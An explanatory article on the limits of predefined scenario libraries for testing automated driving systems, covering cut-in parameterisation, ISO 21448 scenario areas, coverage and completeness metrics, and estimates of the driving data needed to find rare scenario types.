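# Limits of predefined scenario libraries in testing automated driving for rare and compound events

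## What a driving scenario library is and why developers use one

A driving scenario library is a set of traffic situations, fixed before testing begins, that developers of automated vehicles use to test how their systems drive. Each entry describes a stretch of road, the vehicles and people on it, and what they do over several seconds, in enough detail for a simulator or a test-track crew to stage it. Engineers write some entries by hand, extract others from recordings of real traffic, and generate others with programs that combine parameter values.

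The tests examine an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light); perception turns the data into lanes, signs and moving objects; planning chooses a path; and control converts the path into steering and braking. On the six-level scale of the engineering society SAE, the term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system may ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system operates only within stated limits, and when it cannot finish the trip, it must itself reach a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. Level 5 has no such limits.

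Those limits form the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, times and traffic for which the developer designed the system. An ODD can be narrow, as it is for an automated lane keeping system, a Level 3 system for motorways. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) summarises the original version of UN Regulation 157, which allows such a system to operate only up to 60 km/h and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation. Standard 21448 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) also defines the term "ego vehicle" for the vehicle under analysis, from whose point of view engineers describe a scenario.

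### One cut-in at three levels of detail

In a motorway cut-in, a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle. Regulation 157 lists this scenario among its six groups of tests. To turn such a description into a simulation, most of the field uses a scheme from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). The paper proposes describing scenarios at three levels, because safety experts need plain language, which machines handle badly, while simulators need exact numbers, which people cannot easily discuss.

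A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words. For example, the ego vehicle drives at constant speed, and at some moment a car in an adjacent lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane. At this level, a library holds scenario categories, such as "cut-in" or "lead vehicle brakes".

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. Tenbrock and colleagues describe the cut-in with nine parameters: the two vehicles' starting speeds, the starting distance between them, the side the other car comes from, its offset from the centre of its lane before and after the manoeuvre, the gap at which it starts to change lanes, the distance it travels while changing lanes, and its final speed. Menzel and colleagues also allow probability distributions over the ranges and conditions that link parameters, such as requiring an overtaking vehicle to be faster than the one it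 overtakes. Practitioners have hardly used such links, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025), and the common file format for logical scenarios, OpenSCENARIO XML, does not support them.

A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 16 m/s (about 58 km/h) and another car drives at 12 m/s in the lane to its right. The other car starts moving into the ego vehicle's lane when the gap between them is 14 m. The gap closes at 4 m/s, so the time to collision (the time until contact if both vehicles hold their speeds) is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 seconds. Tenbrock and colleagues start the manoeuvre five seconds into the simulation so that the system under test has time to initialise. The vehicles must therefore start 14 + 5 × 4 = 34 m apart.

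The researchers took the values for their own set from highD, a collection of drone recordings of motorways around Cologne with about 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 km of driving. A program treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and stored the parameters of every cut-in it found. Most of these drivers were travelling at 100 to 130 km/h, far above the 60 km/h limit of a lane keeping system. The researchers therefore discarded every cut-in in which the ego vehicle started at more than 70 km/h. This left 136 cut-ins, eight of which began with a gap of less than 5 m.

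They then replayed the 136 in two open-source simulators, esmini and CARLA. Even a concrete scenario drawn from real traffic is a simplified copy of it. Here the other car is a scripted actor that, once triggered, follows a fixed S-shaped curve into the new lane, whatever the ego vehicle does. In esmini, the root-mean-square difference between its simulated and recorded sideways positions was 0.40 m, and the simulated lane changes were slightly gentler than the real ones. The version of CARLA they used did not support the curve, so they substituted a straight line.

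The scenario leaves the ego vehicle's behavior open, because that behavior is what is being tested. Neurohr and colleagues note that the original definition of "concrete scenario" was unclear on this point, since it could mean either a complete history of every vehicle's movements or only the conditions from which a simulator computes one. Testing requires the second kind, along with a criterion for passing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses the term "test case" only for a scenario that includes such a criterion. Regulation 157 provides one for the cut-in. According to the text reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, the system must avoid a collision if the other car maintains its lower speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a defined reference point, and the time to collision satisfies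 a formula based on the difference in speed.

### Where the scenarios come from

Researchers have put most of their effort into data. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, sorted 159 articles on scenario generation by technique and found the data-driven ones to be the largest group. Expert knowledge and systematic combination were two of the others. (The remaining two were random choice and optimisation, in which a program searches for scenarios that score high on some measure of danger.)

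Experts derive scenarios from traffic law, functional specifications and safety analyses. Some build an ontology, a formal vocabulary of road parts, road users and their relations, from which a program can derive situations. This method can produce situations that no camera has recorded. It also covers road layout, roadworks and weather, whereas the data-driven articles in Birkemeyer and colleagues' review concentrate on moving road users. Engineers can check the catalogue against the vocabulary to look for gaps. However, Tenbrock and colleagues warn that these scenarios may not resemble real traffic, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, add that expert vocabularies can lag behind changes in traffic rules and driving habits.

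Recorded driving provides realistic values and shows how often each occurs, which experts cannot supply, but it contains only what happened during recording. The highD recordings include no crashes, no pedestrians crossing and hardly any stationary vehicles, so several of the tests in Regulation 157 had no counterpart in the data. Even ordinary categories can lack severe cases. Among the 38 cases of a braking lead vehicle that Tenbrock and colleagues extracted, the hardest braking was 3.3 m/s², compared with the 6 m/s² that the regulation specifies. Harder braking did occur in the recordings, but at speeds that the 70 km/h filter removed. A library built from these cases alone would have omitted harder braking, the manoeuvre that matters most, despite being faithful to the data.

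Crash records correct part of this bias, because they cover only cases that ended in a crash, and they are also cheap. Zhou and colleagues cite a typology of pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency NHTSA, and a project that rebuilt 18 concrete scenarios from textual descriptions of this kind.

In the combination approach, the tester divides each parameter's range into intervals, and a program assembles test cases from them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. In the cut-in above, the starting distance follows from the other values, which leaves seven continuous parameters and a choice of two sides. Ten values for each of the seven give 20 million concrete scenarios for a single category on a single road. Combinatorial methods therefore use a much smaller set in which every combination of values of any two parameters, or any three, appears at least once. This set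 can include combinations that nobody has seen or imagined. Zhou and colleagues observe that the results can be formally diverse without being representative of real driving, and they judge that all these traditional methods work best in well-understood, regulated settings such as motorways.

Developers mix the three, and they are becoming harder to tell apart. Since 2023, a growing number of tools have used large language models to turn crash reports or traffic rules directly into files that a simulator can run. Once a developer freezes a set of these files and tests against it, that set is also a scenario library.

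### What developers gain from a library

Researchers turned to scenarios because they judged road driving alone too slow. Zhou and colleagues trace this shift to a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, which showed that proving safety statistically would require driving an impractical distance on public roads. Menzel and colleagues also ruled out validation by distance driven for the higher levels of automation because it would cost too much.

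Unlike a long drive, a scenario library gives developers repeatable tests. A cut-in on a public road happens once, while a concrete scenario with fixed values can run a thousand times with no one at risk. Engineers can therefore compare software versions. If last month's version braked in time and this month's does not, they know that the traffic did not cause the difference. Each test can also be traced to the reason it exists. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) attributes this traceability to the three-level scheme, in which every concrete scenario is a sample of a logical one, which in turn details a functional one based on a use case. Traceability is useful under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, which requires every test case specification to name the item being verified and the expected behaviour.

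*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a limit of comparing software versions on the same scenario. In its example, the ego vehicle should change lanes into a gap between two cars. One version moves into the gap but comes too close to the car in front, which exposes a fault. The next version keeps larger distances and, given the same gap, never changes lanes. It passes, but the test no longer examines a lane change. Hauer and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the scenario categories but generate new concrete scenarios for every version. This makes the tests somewhat less repeatable but keeps them able to expose faults.

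### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by parts that break or software that departs from its specification, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything in the vehicle works as built. In one of ISO 21448's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off such a reaction a triggering condition, and it sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

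| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2: assess the risk and modify the system until it is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3: test widely enough to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each occurs and how severe the outcome is. One unknown scenario that occurs every week can pose more risk than a thousand known ones that almost never occur. Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the system, so the same cut-in may belong in area 2 (known hazardous) for one software version and in area 1 (known non-hazardous) for the next.

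A library's scenarios belong in the upper row because they are already known. Running them shows which are hazardous for the current software, and fixing the software moves those from right to left. Testing can also shrink the lower row. Reichenbächer and colleagues list systematic or random variation of scenario parameters among ISO's methods for finding unknown scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety argument for a pedestrian emergency brake, explains that a hazardous scenario becomes known when validation uncovers it. The developer can then add it to the library. But ISO asks, in a separate clause, for separate evidence on what remains unknown, and Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that ISO supplies no metric for how completely a set of scenarios represents the real world. Manufacturers and approval bodies have to settle that themselves.

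### Rare, compound and emergent

According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), an unknown dangerous scenario can arise from a factor that nobody had considered or from an untried combination of familiar factors. These two origins need different remedies. Traffic among several automated vehicles is a further source of trouble.

A rare event is a situation that occurs very infrequently per kilometre or per scenario observed, such as a riderless horse trotting towards the ego vehicle along a motorway. Developers may eventually add such an event to the library after collecting more data or consulting a more inventive expert.

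In a compound event, several conditions or incidents, each perhaps ordinary, occur together or in sequence. For example, the ego vehicle leaves a tunnel into low sun on a wet road just as a van cuts in. The library may hold one test for glare, one for wet asphalt and 136 for cut-ins, but none that combines all three. Compound events are often rare as well. If each of three independent conditions accompanied one cut-in in a hundred, all three would accompany one in a million. But real conditions are seldom independent (rain brings both spray and longer braking distances), so the true figure may be much higher. ISO's definition of a triggering condition allows for such cases, since it includes several conditions that build up gradually.

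An emergent multi-vehicle failure occurs when several vehicles interact and the group fails, even though each vehicle passes its own tests. For example, a van cuts in ahead of the first of ten automated cars in a line, and that car brakes gently and correctly. The second brakes a little harder to keep its distance, the third harder still, and the tenth stops on a motorway in front of a lorry. Each car would pass the cut-in test alone. A scripted actor cannot reproduce this failure because it does not respond to what the ego vehicle does.

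The argument that passing every scenario in a library is evidence about situations outside it rests on an old practice in software testing, which Hauer and colleagues apply to driving. Testers divide all possible inputs into blocks of inputs that they expect the system to handle alike, and try a few from each. If the system copes with a cut-in at 14 m, and with harder ones at the edge of the range, it will probably cope with one at 15 m. This inference holds only if the new situation belongs to a block and the system really does handle that block's members alike. It does not cover the horse, which belongs to no block. The van at the tunnel mouth belongs to three, and passing tests from each does not show how the system handles all three together.

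## How scenario coverage is defined and measured

Coverage is the share of a stated reference that a set of scenarios represents. The reference may be an operational design domain, a list of scenario categories, a set of recordings or a grid of parameter values. The same library can score 100% against one reference and 7% against another, so a coverage figure means little unless the developer names the reference.

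*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether the reference used to measure coverage leaves out anything that happens in real traffic. Coverage has degrees, so a library can cover 80% of the categories. Completeness is binary because a scheme of categories either captures every relevant driving situation adequately for a given use or does not. The paper applies the term "completeness" only to schemes of categories, since nobody could list every concrete scenario in a continuous space. A library with examples of every category on its list has full coverage of that list, but if no category fits the riderless horse on the motorway, the list is incomplete and the coverage figure doesn't show it.

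Nobody can prove by inspection that a scheme is complete, so Glasmacher and colleagues propose a way to argue for it. They break the claim into smaller ones about the road, the weather, the moving road users and so on. For each one, they state the opposite (for example, that some kind of encounter is missing) and look for evidence that would confirm it. They tried this on inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories from four urban junctions. Each basic category describes an encounter between the ego vehicle and one other road user. A program found 59,253 such encounters, with at least one in every second of the recordings. The detection rules had to describe what they detect in positive terms, because a catch-all category can hide what a scheme has missed. A scheme that sorted everything into "vehicles" and "non-vehicles", for example, would classify a horse without showing that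 a horse was there.

The researchers call four junctions far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They also assumed a system that reacts only to how others move, and set aside perception problems. Each basic category involves one other road user, so even if these categories account for the recordings without a gap, any number of compound situations involving three or more road users may remain unexamined. The scheme allows for combined scenarios, but the researchers checked the recordings for the basic ones. Glasmacher and colleagues point out that any such coverage argument also becomes outdated as new types of road user and new road layouts appear.

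### From lines of code to situations on the road

The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where the simplest measure is the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, explain why this is not enough for a robot or an automated car. Suppose the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, and the testers try all three. They have covered everything in the program that deals with weather, but may still not notice that it does not account for snow. Checking every written requirement has the same weakness, because it does not reveal missing requirements.

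Situation coverage is a proposed measure of the range of external situations in which testers have tried the vehicle. Under the proposal, the measure must yield a percentage, which rules out using the share of all faults found, because nobody knows the total number of faults. It must also be possible to reach 100% in practice, which rules out using the share of all possible road maps.

Meeting both demands requires leaving out detail. In the researchers' worked example, a car drives through a simulated road network, and they describe each junction only by the compass directions from which roads meet it. Four possible directions give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes, excluding the case with no roads. The example also includes four types of road user: car, bicycle, heavy goods vehicle and pedestrian. The tester must cover 15 + 4 = 19 cases if the car has to encounter each shape and each type at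 least once, or 15 × 4 = 60 if it has to encounter each type at each shape.

The longer list gives a better chance of exposing faults such as software that ignores how far a lorry's rear swings out in a turn. But that fault appears only if the lorry comes from a particular side at a particular moment, and the boxes specify neither the side nor the moment. Alexander and colleagues concede that a tester could tick all 60 boxes without running a suitable case.

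Each box also rests on the assumption that the vehicle handles everything inside it alike. They want a theory to support this assumption, based for instance on past problems with similar systems, and experiments with planted faults to test it. In one later trial of this kind, at a simulated junction, situation coverage had no advantage over random tests. They defend situation coverage only as one part of a broader safety effort. They justify the strict form of code coverage required by the aviation standard DO-178C in the same way, although they think the grounds for trusting it are flimsy. They add that anyone who declares a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covers an adequate range of situations, and a number at least lets others examine that claim.

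### Four metrics for a scenario database

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, reject kilometres driven and the number of simulated scenarios as measures of coverage because neither has an upper limit. For libraries drawn from recorded driving, they ask whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD) and whether they cover the relevant aspects of the recordings.

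Tag-based coverage addresses the ODD. Tags are labels such as "rain" or "vehicle on the left", which should follow from the description of the ODD. For every pair of a tag L and a category C, a program counts the scenarios of that category that carry that tag, N(L, C). The tester decides how many examples, n, are enough. Then:

Tag-based coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

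The sum runs over all pairs, and the minimum prevents a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. Take a small library with two categories, three tags and these counts:

| | Lorry nearby | Rain | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut-in** | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| **Lead vehicle brakes** | 30 | 10 | 7 |

With n = 10, the cut-ins contribute 10 + 4 + 0 = 14 and the braking cases 10 + 10 + 7 = 27. The maximum total is 10 × 3 × 2 = 60, so coverage is 41/60, or 68%. For the same library, coverage rises to 5/6, or 83%, if the tester requires only one example of each pair, and falls to 63/180, or 35%, if the tester requires 30. A reader can tell only from the table, not from these percentages, that the library has no cut-ins in darkness.

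The other three metrics take the recordings as their reference. For time-based coverage, M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at instant t:

Time-based coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) ÷ (n × number of instants)

With n = 1, this metric is the share of recorded time when at least one scenario was under way. Because scenarios can overlap, n can be set higher to count only the time when at least n scenarios were under way at once.

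Actor-based coverage starts from the set A of relevant road users, for example everyone who came within 50 m of the ego vehicle. B is the set of road users who take part in at least one scenario:

Actor-based coverage = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|

A car may count as covered here even if its scenario took place when it was far away and nothing accounts for its behaviour close by. Actor-over-time coverage closes that loophole. Here Tₐ is the set of instants at which road user a is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that involve a at instant t:

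Actor-over-time coverage = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σₐ [Σₜ min(1, K(a, t)) ÷ |Tₐ|]

Suppose a car stays near the ego vehicle for eight seconds and takes part in a scenario for six of them, while a lorry stays for four seconds and takes part throughout. Actor-based coverage is 100%. Actor-over-time coverage is (6/8 + 4/4) ÷ 2, or 87.5%.

### The metrics applied to motorway traffic

De Gelder and colleagues tried all four on highD, the motorway recordings from which Tenbrock and colleagues had taken their 136 slow cut-ins. A program treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for ten scenario categories and found about 237,000 scenarios. The most common category, following a vehicle that drives steadily, occurred 102,308 times, and the least common, merging between two other vehicles, occurred 819 times.

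Each of the researchers' 18 tags appeared at least ten times in every category, so tag-based coverage at n = 10 was 100%. The tags all describe the type, position, relative speed or manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. None concerns weather, light or the road, so the coverage figure relates to a small part of any ODD. A tag applies if any nearby vehicle fits it, and it does not identify which one. All 2,992 cut-ins are tagged "car" and 2,273 of them are also tagged "truck", but these counts do not measure how often a truck was the vehicle cutting in.

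Time-based coverage was lower, because none of the ten categories applied at about 25% of the recorded instants. At those instants, either no other vehicle fitted any of the descriptions or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise time-based coverage to 100%.

The metric exposed a large gap that the perfect tag-based score did not show. An ADS does need to drive properly with nobody ahead of it, but labelling the gap "no leading vehicle" adds no recordings or tests and no information about what happened in those moments. The new category is also defined by an absence, much like the "non-vehicles" that Glasmacher and colleagues reject. A strip of tyre in an otherwise empty lane would fall under "no leading vehicle" and count as covered. De Gelder and colleagues themselves give the extreme case, in which just two categories,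 "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", bring time-based coverage to 100% on any recording.

The actor-based results matter more for failures among several vehicles. Coverage was complete only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and at most 10 m ahead. It was incomplete at 15 m because the second vehicle ahead can be that close in a traffic jam, and none of the ten categories gives that vehicle a main role. Coverage fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. In the line of ten braking cars described earlier, the second car ahead and the cars behind determine how the chain ends. A library built on these categories would have hardly any tests in which those cars matter, and the actor-based metric would show this gap, while the tag-based one would not.

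Detection errors distort all three recording-based metrics. Falsely detected cut-ins, for example, raise the score, and missed ones lower it. Adding categories until they account for every moment of the recordings reduces tag-based coverage, because some of the added categories are rare and have few examples. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what score is high enough. They also note that an ADS must handle the conditions it meets, which may differ from the ODD its designers specified, and none of their metrics measures that difference.

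### Three conditions at once

Tag-based coverage counts the scenarios in a category that have a given tag, one tag at a time. A library might hold ten cut-ins in low sun on dry asphalt and ten under cloud on wet asphalt. Its coverage at n = 10 is full for both low sun and wet asphalt, yet it has no cut-in that combines them. Raising n to 1,000 would not guarantee one, because the developer can meet the target by adding 990 more of each existing kind.

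The obvious remedy is to count pairs of tags within each category. With 18 tags and ten categories, this raises the number of boxes from 180 to 1,530, and counting three tags at a time raises it to 8,160. Combinatorial methods can cover them with far fewer tests than there are boxes. Many boxes will be impossible or nearly so, such as cut-ins on single-lane roads, an example de Gelder and colleagues mention. Unless someone removes these, 100% coverage is unattainable and the metric fails Alexander's second demand. But whoever removes them has to judge which combinations cannot happen, and can easily mistake a rare compound event for an impossible one.

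Developers usually argue coverage for each factor separately, or for two or three together, according to Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*. Their method represents a moment of traffic as a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges are relations such as "leads" or "drives in the opposite direction". A program then searches the graph for 18 hand-defined patterns of two to five road users. One scene can contain several patterns, so the program can also count patterns that occur together.

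The researchers compared 17,000 real scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes of simulated traffic. Following combined with overtaking occurred in 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. For merging combined with a chain of three vehicles, the figures were 12.7% and 2.1%. The simulated traffic came from a script that varied drivers' behaviour partly at random, so the gap does not show how much a carefully built library would lack. The names of the pairs also do not match those of the 18 patterns, so it is hard to know exactly what the program counted. The method is still an advance on tag counts because it compares combinations of several road users directly with real traffic, and a developer could apply it to a library.

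Each of these graphs represents a single moment, so it does not capture the order of events, and neither do tag counts. Order matters because a van that cuts in just before the sun blinds the cameras poses a different problem from one that cuts in just after. *STADA* (2026) extends an earlier measure of individual scenes to specifications of how scenes follow one another.

### Coverage of parameter ranges

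Categories and tags do not specify how fast the van moves or how much room it leaves. To measure coverage of these parameters, testers divide each one's range into intervals, called bins, and count how many bins their tests have reached.

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure coverage for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists by dividing five parameters into bins: seven for the vehicle's speed, five for the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist, eight for the angle of approach, nine for the starting distance and six for the time of appearance. With equal weights, their coverage index is the average share of bins reached across the five parameters. After more than 1,000 simulated runs, the index was 100%, which they describe as comprehensive exploration of the parameter space.

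Nine runs could have achieved the same score, because each run uses one value of every parameter and the longest list, distance, has nine values. The full grid has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, of which 1,000 runs can cover at most 6.6%. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as high speed with a short time to collision. That figure does measure coverage of combinations, but it leaves out any dangerous ones that had not been identified in advance.

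*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a broader review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), describes two other approaches from 2023. One, by Weissensteiner and colleagues, breaks the ODD down into logical scenarios but likewise treats continuous parameters one at a time. The other, by Glasmacher and colleagues, treats them jointly. It represents each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid in the space of all parameters, then divides the volume the ellipsoids fill together by the volume that unlimited recording would eventually fill. It estimates the latter by fitting a curve (a cumulative Weibull distribution) to the growth in filled volume so far. The curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it, so 100% coverage would require infinite data. The ceiling is also extrapolated from existing recordings, so it does not reflect kinds of events that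 have not yet occurred in them.

The number of runs needed for joint coverage grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten bins per parameter, 10,000 runs can fill every cell for four parameters, but at most a tenth of the cells for five and a thousandth for seven, the number of continuous parameters in the motorway cut-in. Widening the bins raises the coverage score without further testing. For seven parameters, merging neighbouring bins in pairs increases the share of cells that 10,000 runs can fill from 0.1% to 12.8%. Standards documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles, require well-defined coverage of the operating domain but, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), leave the bin boundaries to more specific standards or expert judgement.

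Practitioners report the same difficulty. *From Research to Practice* (2026) asked them about a method that learns from real examples of a manoeuvre how its parameters vary together, then generates plausible variations. They considered the method highly relevant and close to their own work, but still found it hard to set coverage targets and judge what coverage is achievable. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that no coverage criteria exist to guide the choice of tests from the huge number of combinations of road layout and moving traffic. Dozens of coverage criteria do exist, but the paper calls for ones that would capture all hazardous situations with high probability, and none of the metrics described so far comes with evidence that a given score achieves this.

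### Coverage among six types of metric

In a 2025 review, De Gelder and colleagues sort scenario metrics into six types and find no single best metric for any type. They wrote the review for SUNRISE, a European project on safety assurance that also supported the two 2024 papers on coverage and completeness.

| Type | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains everything needed to run and judge it | Situations that nobody has described |
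| Coverage | How far a set of scenarios addresses an ODD | How often each situation occurs and how dangerous it is |
| Criticality | The danger within one scenario, for example by time to collision | The safety of the ADS as a whole |
| Diversity | How much scenarios differ from one another | In the simplest versions, whether the differences matter to the ADS |
| Exposure | How likely a scenario is on the road | Events too rare to appear in the data |
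| Complexity | How demanding a scenario is for a driver or an ADS | Anything outside the chosen factors, on which there is no agreement |

"Completeness" here refers to the detail within each scenario, which is a narrower meaning than in Glasmacher and colleagues' paper. A library can be complete in this sense and still lack whole categories of scenarios.

Exposure estimates could complement coverage by showing how much an empty box matters, but they are weakest for compound events. Estimating the joint distribution of many parameters takes a great deal of data, so researchers commonly assume that the parameters are independent, and thus underestimate how often correlated conditions coincide. The review describes one method that fits a distribution to each parameter separately and treats the range containing 99% of cases as "reasonably foreseeable", the phrase that Regulation 157 uses for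 the collisions a system must prevent. This definition excludes values beyond that range. A later method drops the assumption of independence, and another uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions.

De Gelder and colleagues also warn that a low coverage score is not necessarily a fault. A library for tunnels, for example, should contain no rain. The types of coverage can also conflict, since a developer who adds rare cases for diversity may end up with a set that no longer represents ordinary traffic. Some coverage metrics in the review are measured against the ADS itself, such as the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate. These metrics can only count what the system already contains.

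### Automated labelling and generated scenarios

Scenarios have to be labeled before they can be counted. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate that labeling takes a person 10 to 15 minutes per scene, and they set out to automate it for Nuro's vehicle fleet. They use a reference list of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the ego vehicle's path, from a large US study of human drivers.

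The SCOUT study used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each. A largely automatic tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. They trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, on 8,000 of the labelled scenes and used it to label the 80,000 unlabelled ones. They then used the model's labels to train SCOUT, a much smaller network that works on data the vehicle's perception software has already computed. On the 2,000 scenes held back for testing, the large model achieved an F1 score of 0.84 (a measure that combines missed conflicts and false alarms, with 1 as the best value), and SCOUT achieved 0.80. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene and used 1.6 GB of memory, while the large model took 69.4 seconds and used 42.7 GB.

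That is a small loss of accuracy for a large saving, which makes it realistic to monitor coverage across a whole fleet. The figures are less reassuring for rare events. The published scores are averages over four broad groups of conflicts, so they could hide poor results on a rare type. SCOUT also learns its teacher's mistakes. Above all, the list is fixed, so the correct output for an event outside the 68 types is "no" 68 times, the same as for an uneventful scene. The pipeline also extracts scenes from the raw recordings only when sensor data, such as hard braking or a short distance, suggest an interaction, so an unusual event without such signs may never reach the labelling stage.

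With generated scenarios, testers must decide whether to count coverage before or after a run, a distinction Alexander and colleagues had already made. Before the run, a tester knows only that the map has a crossroads and a lorry on it, and has to wait until afterwards to check whether the car met the lorry at the crossroads. The two counts can differ widely even with scripted actors, as in Hauer and colleagues' example of a lane-change test in which the new software never changes lanes.

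The gap between the conditions a tester requests and those that occur widens with world models, neural networks that generate the surrounding traffic in response to the ego vehicle's driving. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three quantities: the conditions requested, the conditions that occurred, and those that occurred and are backed by plausible evidence, excluding duplicates and simulator artefacts. Valid coverage is the share of requested bins with such evidence. The paper also scores pairs of features, such as type of interaction and level of risk, because failures often arise from context and behaviour together. However, the final score is a weighted sum, so good results on single features can offset poor results on pairs.

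A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In tests of the scheme with two driving systems and six kinds of prompt, 304 of 360 requests produced everything the tester had asked for, and 56 produced only part of it. A developer who counted requests would have recorded all 360 as covered.

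## How much driving data it takes to find rare scenario types

None of the coverage metrics shows whether a scenario type is missing because nobody has recorded it yet. Suppose a developer has sorted 50,000 recorded scenarios into 45 types, and the latest few thousand have added no new types. How common could a 46th type still be?

Hauer and colleagues estimate how much data is needed using the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random football stickers a collector must buy to fill an album. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker, and each scenario type to a space in the album. Because the number of scenario types is unknown, the researchers add one hypothetical unseen type, with probability p per scenario, and scale down the probabilities of the known types so that the total remains 1. A program draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, including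 the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. S is the number of draws that is enough in a chosen share τ of the runs, such as 95%. If the developer has more than S real scenarios with no new type among them, a type as common as p is probably not missing, because the data would have contained it with probability at least τ.

### A formula for the number of scenarios

A short derivation reproduces most of the simulation results. One random scenario fails to show a type of probability p with probability 1 − p. For S independent scenarios, the probability is (1 − p)^S, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pS). Setting this equal to the accepted risk of missing the type, 1 − τ, gives:

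S = −ln(1 − τ) ÷ p

The numerator is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. The table compares the formula with Hauer and colleagues' simulations for three of their four sets of known types.

| p | Confidence | Formula | 15 motorway types | 45 motorway types | 30 city types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 2,996 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 46,007 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 29,957 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 47,876 |
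| 0.0001 | 99% | 46,052 | 45,930 | 46,561 | 63,862 |
| 0.00001 | 95% | 299,573 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,600 |

Tripling the number of motorway types hardly changes the result, because the other types turn up during the wait for the rarest one. The city set differs because it already contains 15 types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. For p = 0.001, most of the time in the program is the wait for those known types to reappear. A developer who already has examples of them doesn't need to wait, so the formula is the better guide to whether a new type is missing.

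In the last row, the two motorway results are 11% higher than the formula's value. The city result and the fourth set's result (299,330) agree with the formula, so 300,000 is the figure to rely on. The motorway results would fit p = 0.000009.

A developer can feasibly collect 300,000 scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues found roughly five scenarios per kilometre in the highD motorway recordings, and at that rate 300,000 scenarios take about 56,000 km of driving. A type that makes up one scenario in 100,000 would occur about every 19,000 km, or about once a year for many motorists.

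### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that scenarios are independent, but those in traffic recordings rarely are. Each highD vehicle serves in turn as the ego vehicle, so a burst tyre that makes 20 drivers brake could enter the data 20 times. If every event appeared 20 times, 50,000 scenarios would carry only as much information as 2,500 independent ones. At 95% confidence, the developer could then rule out only missing types that occur more often than about once in 830 scenarios, instead of once in 17,000.

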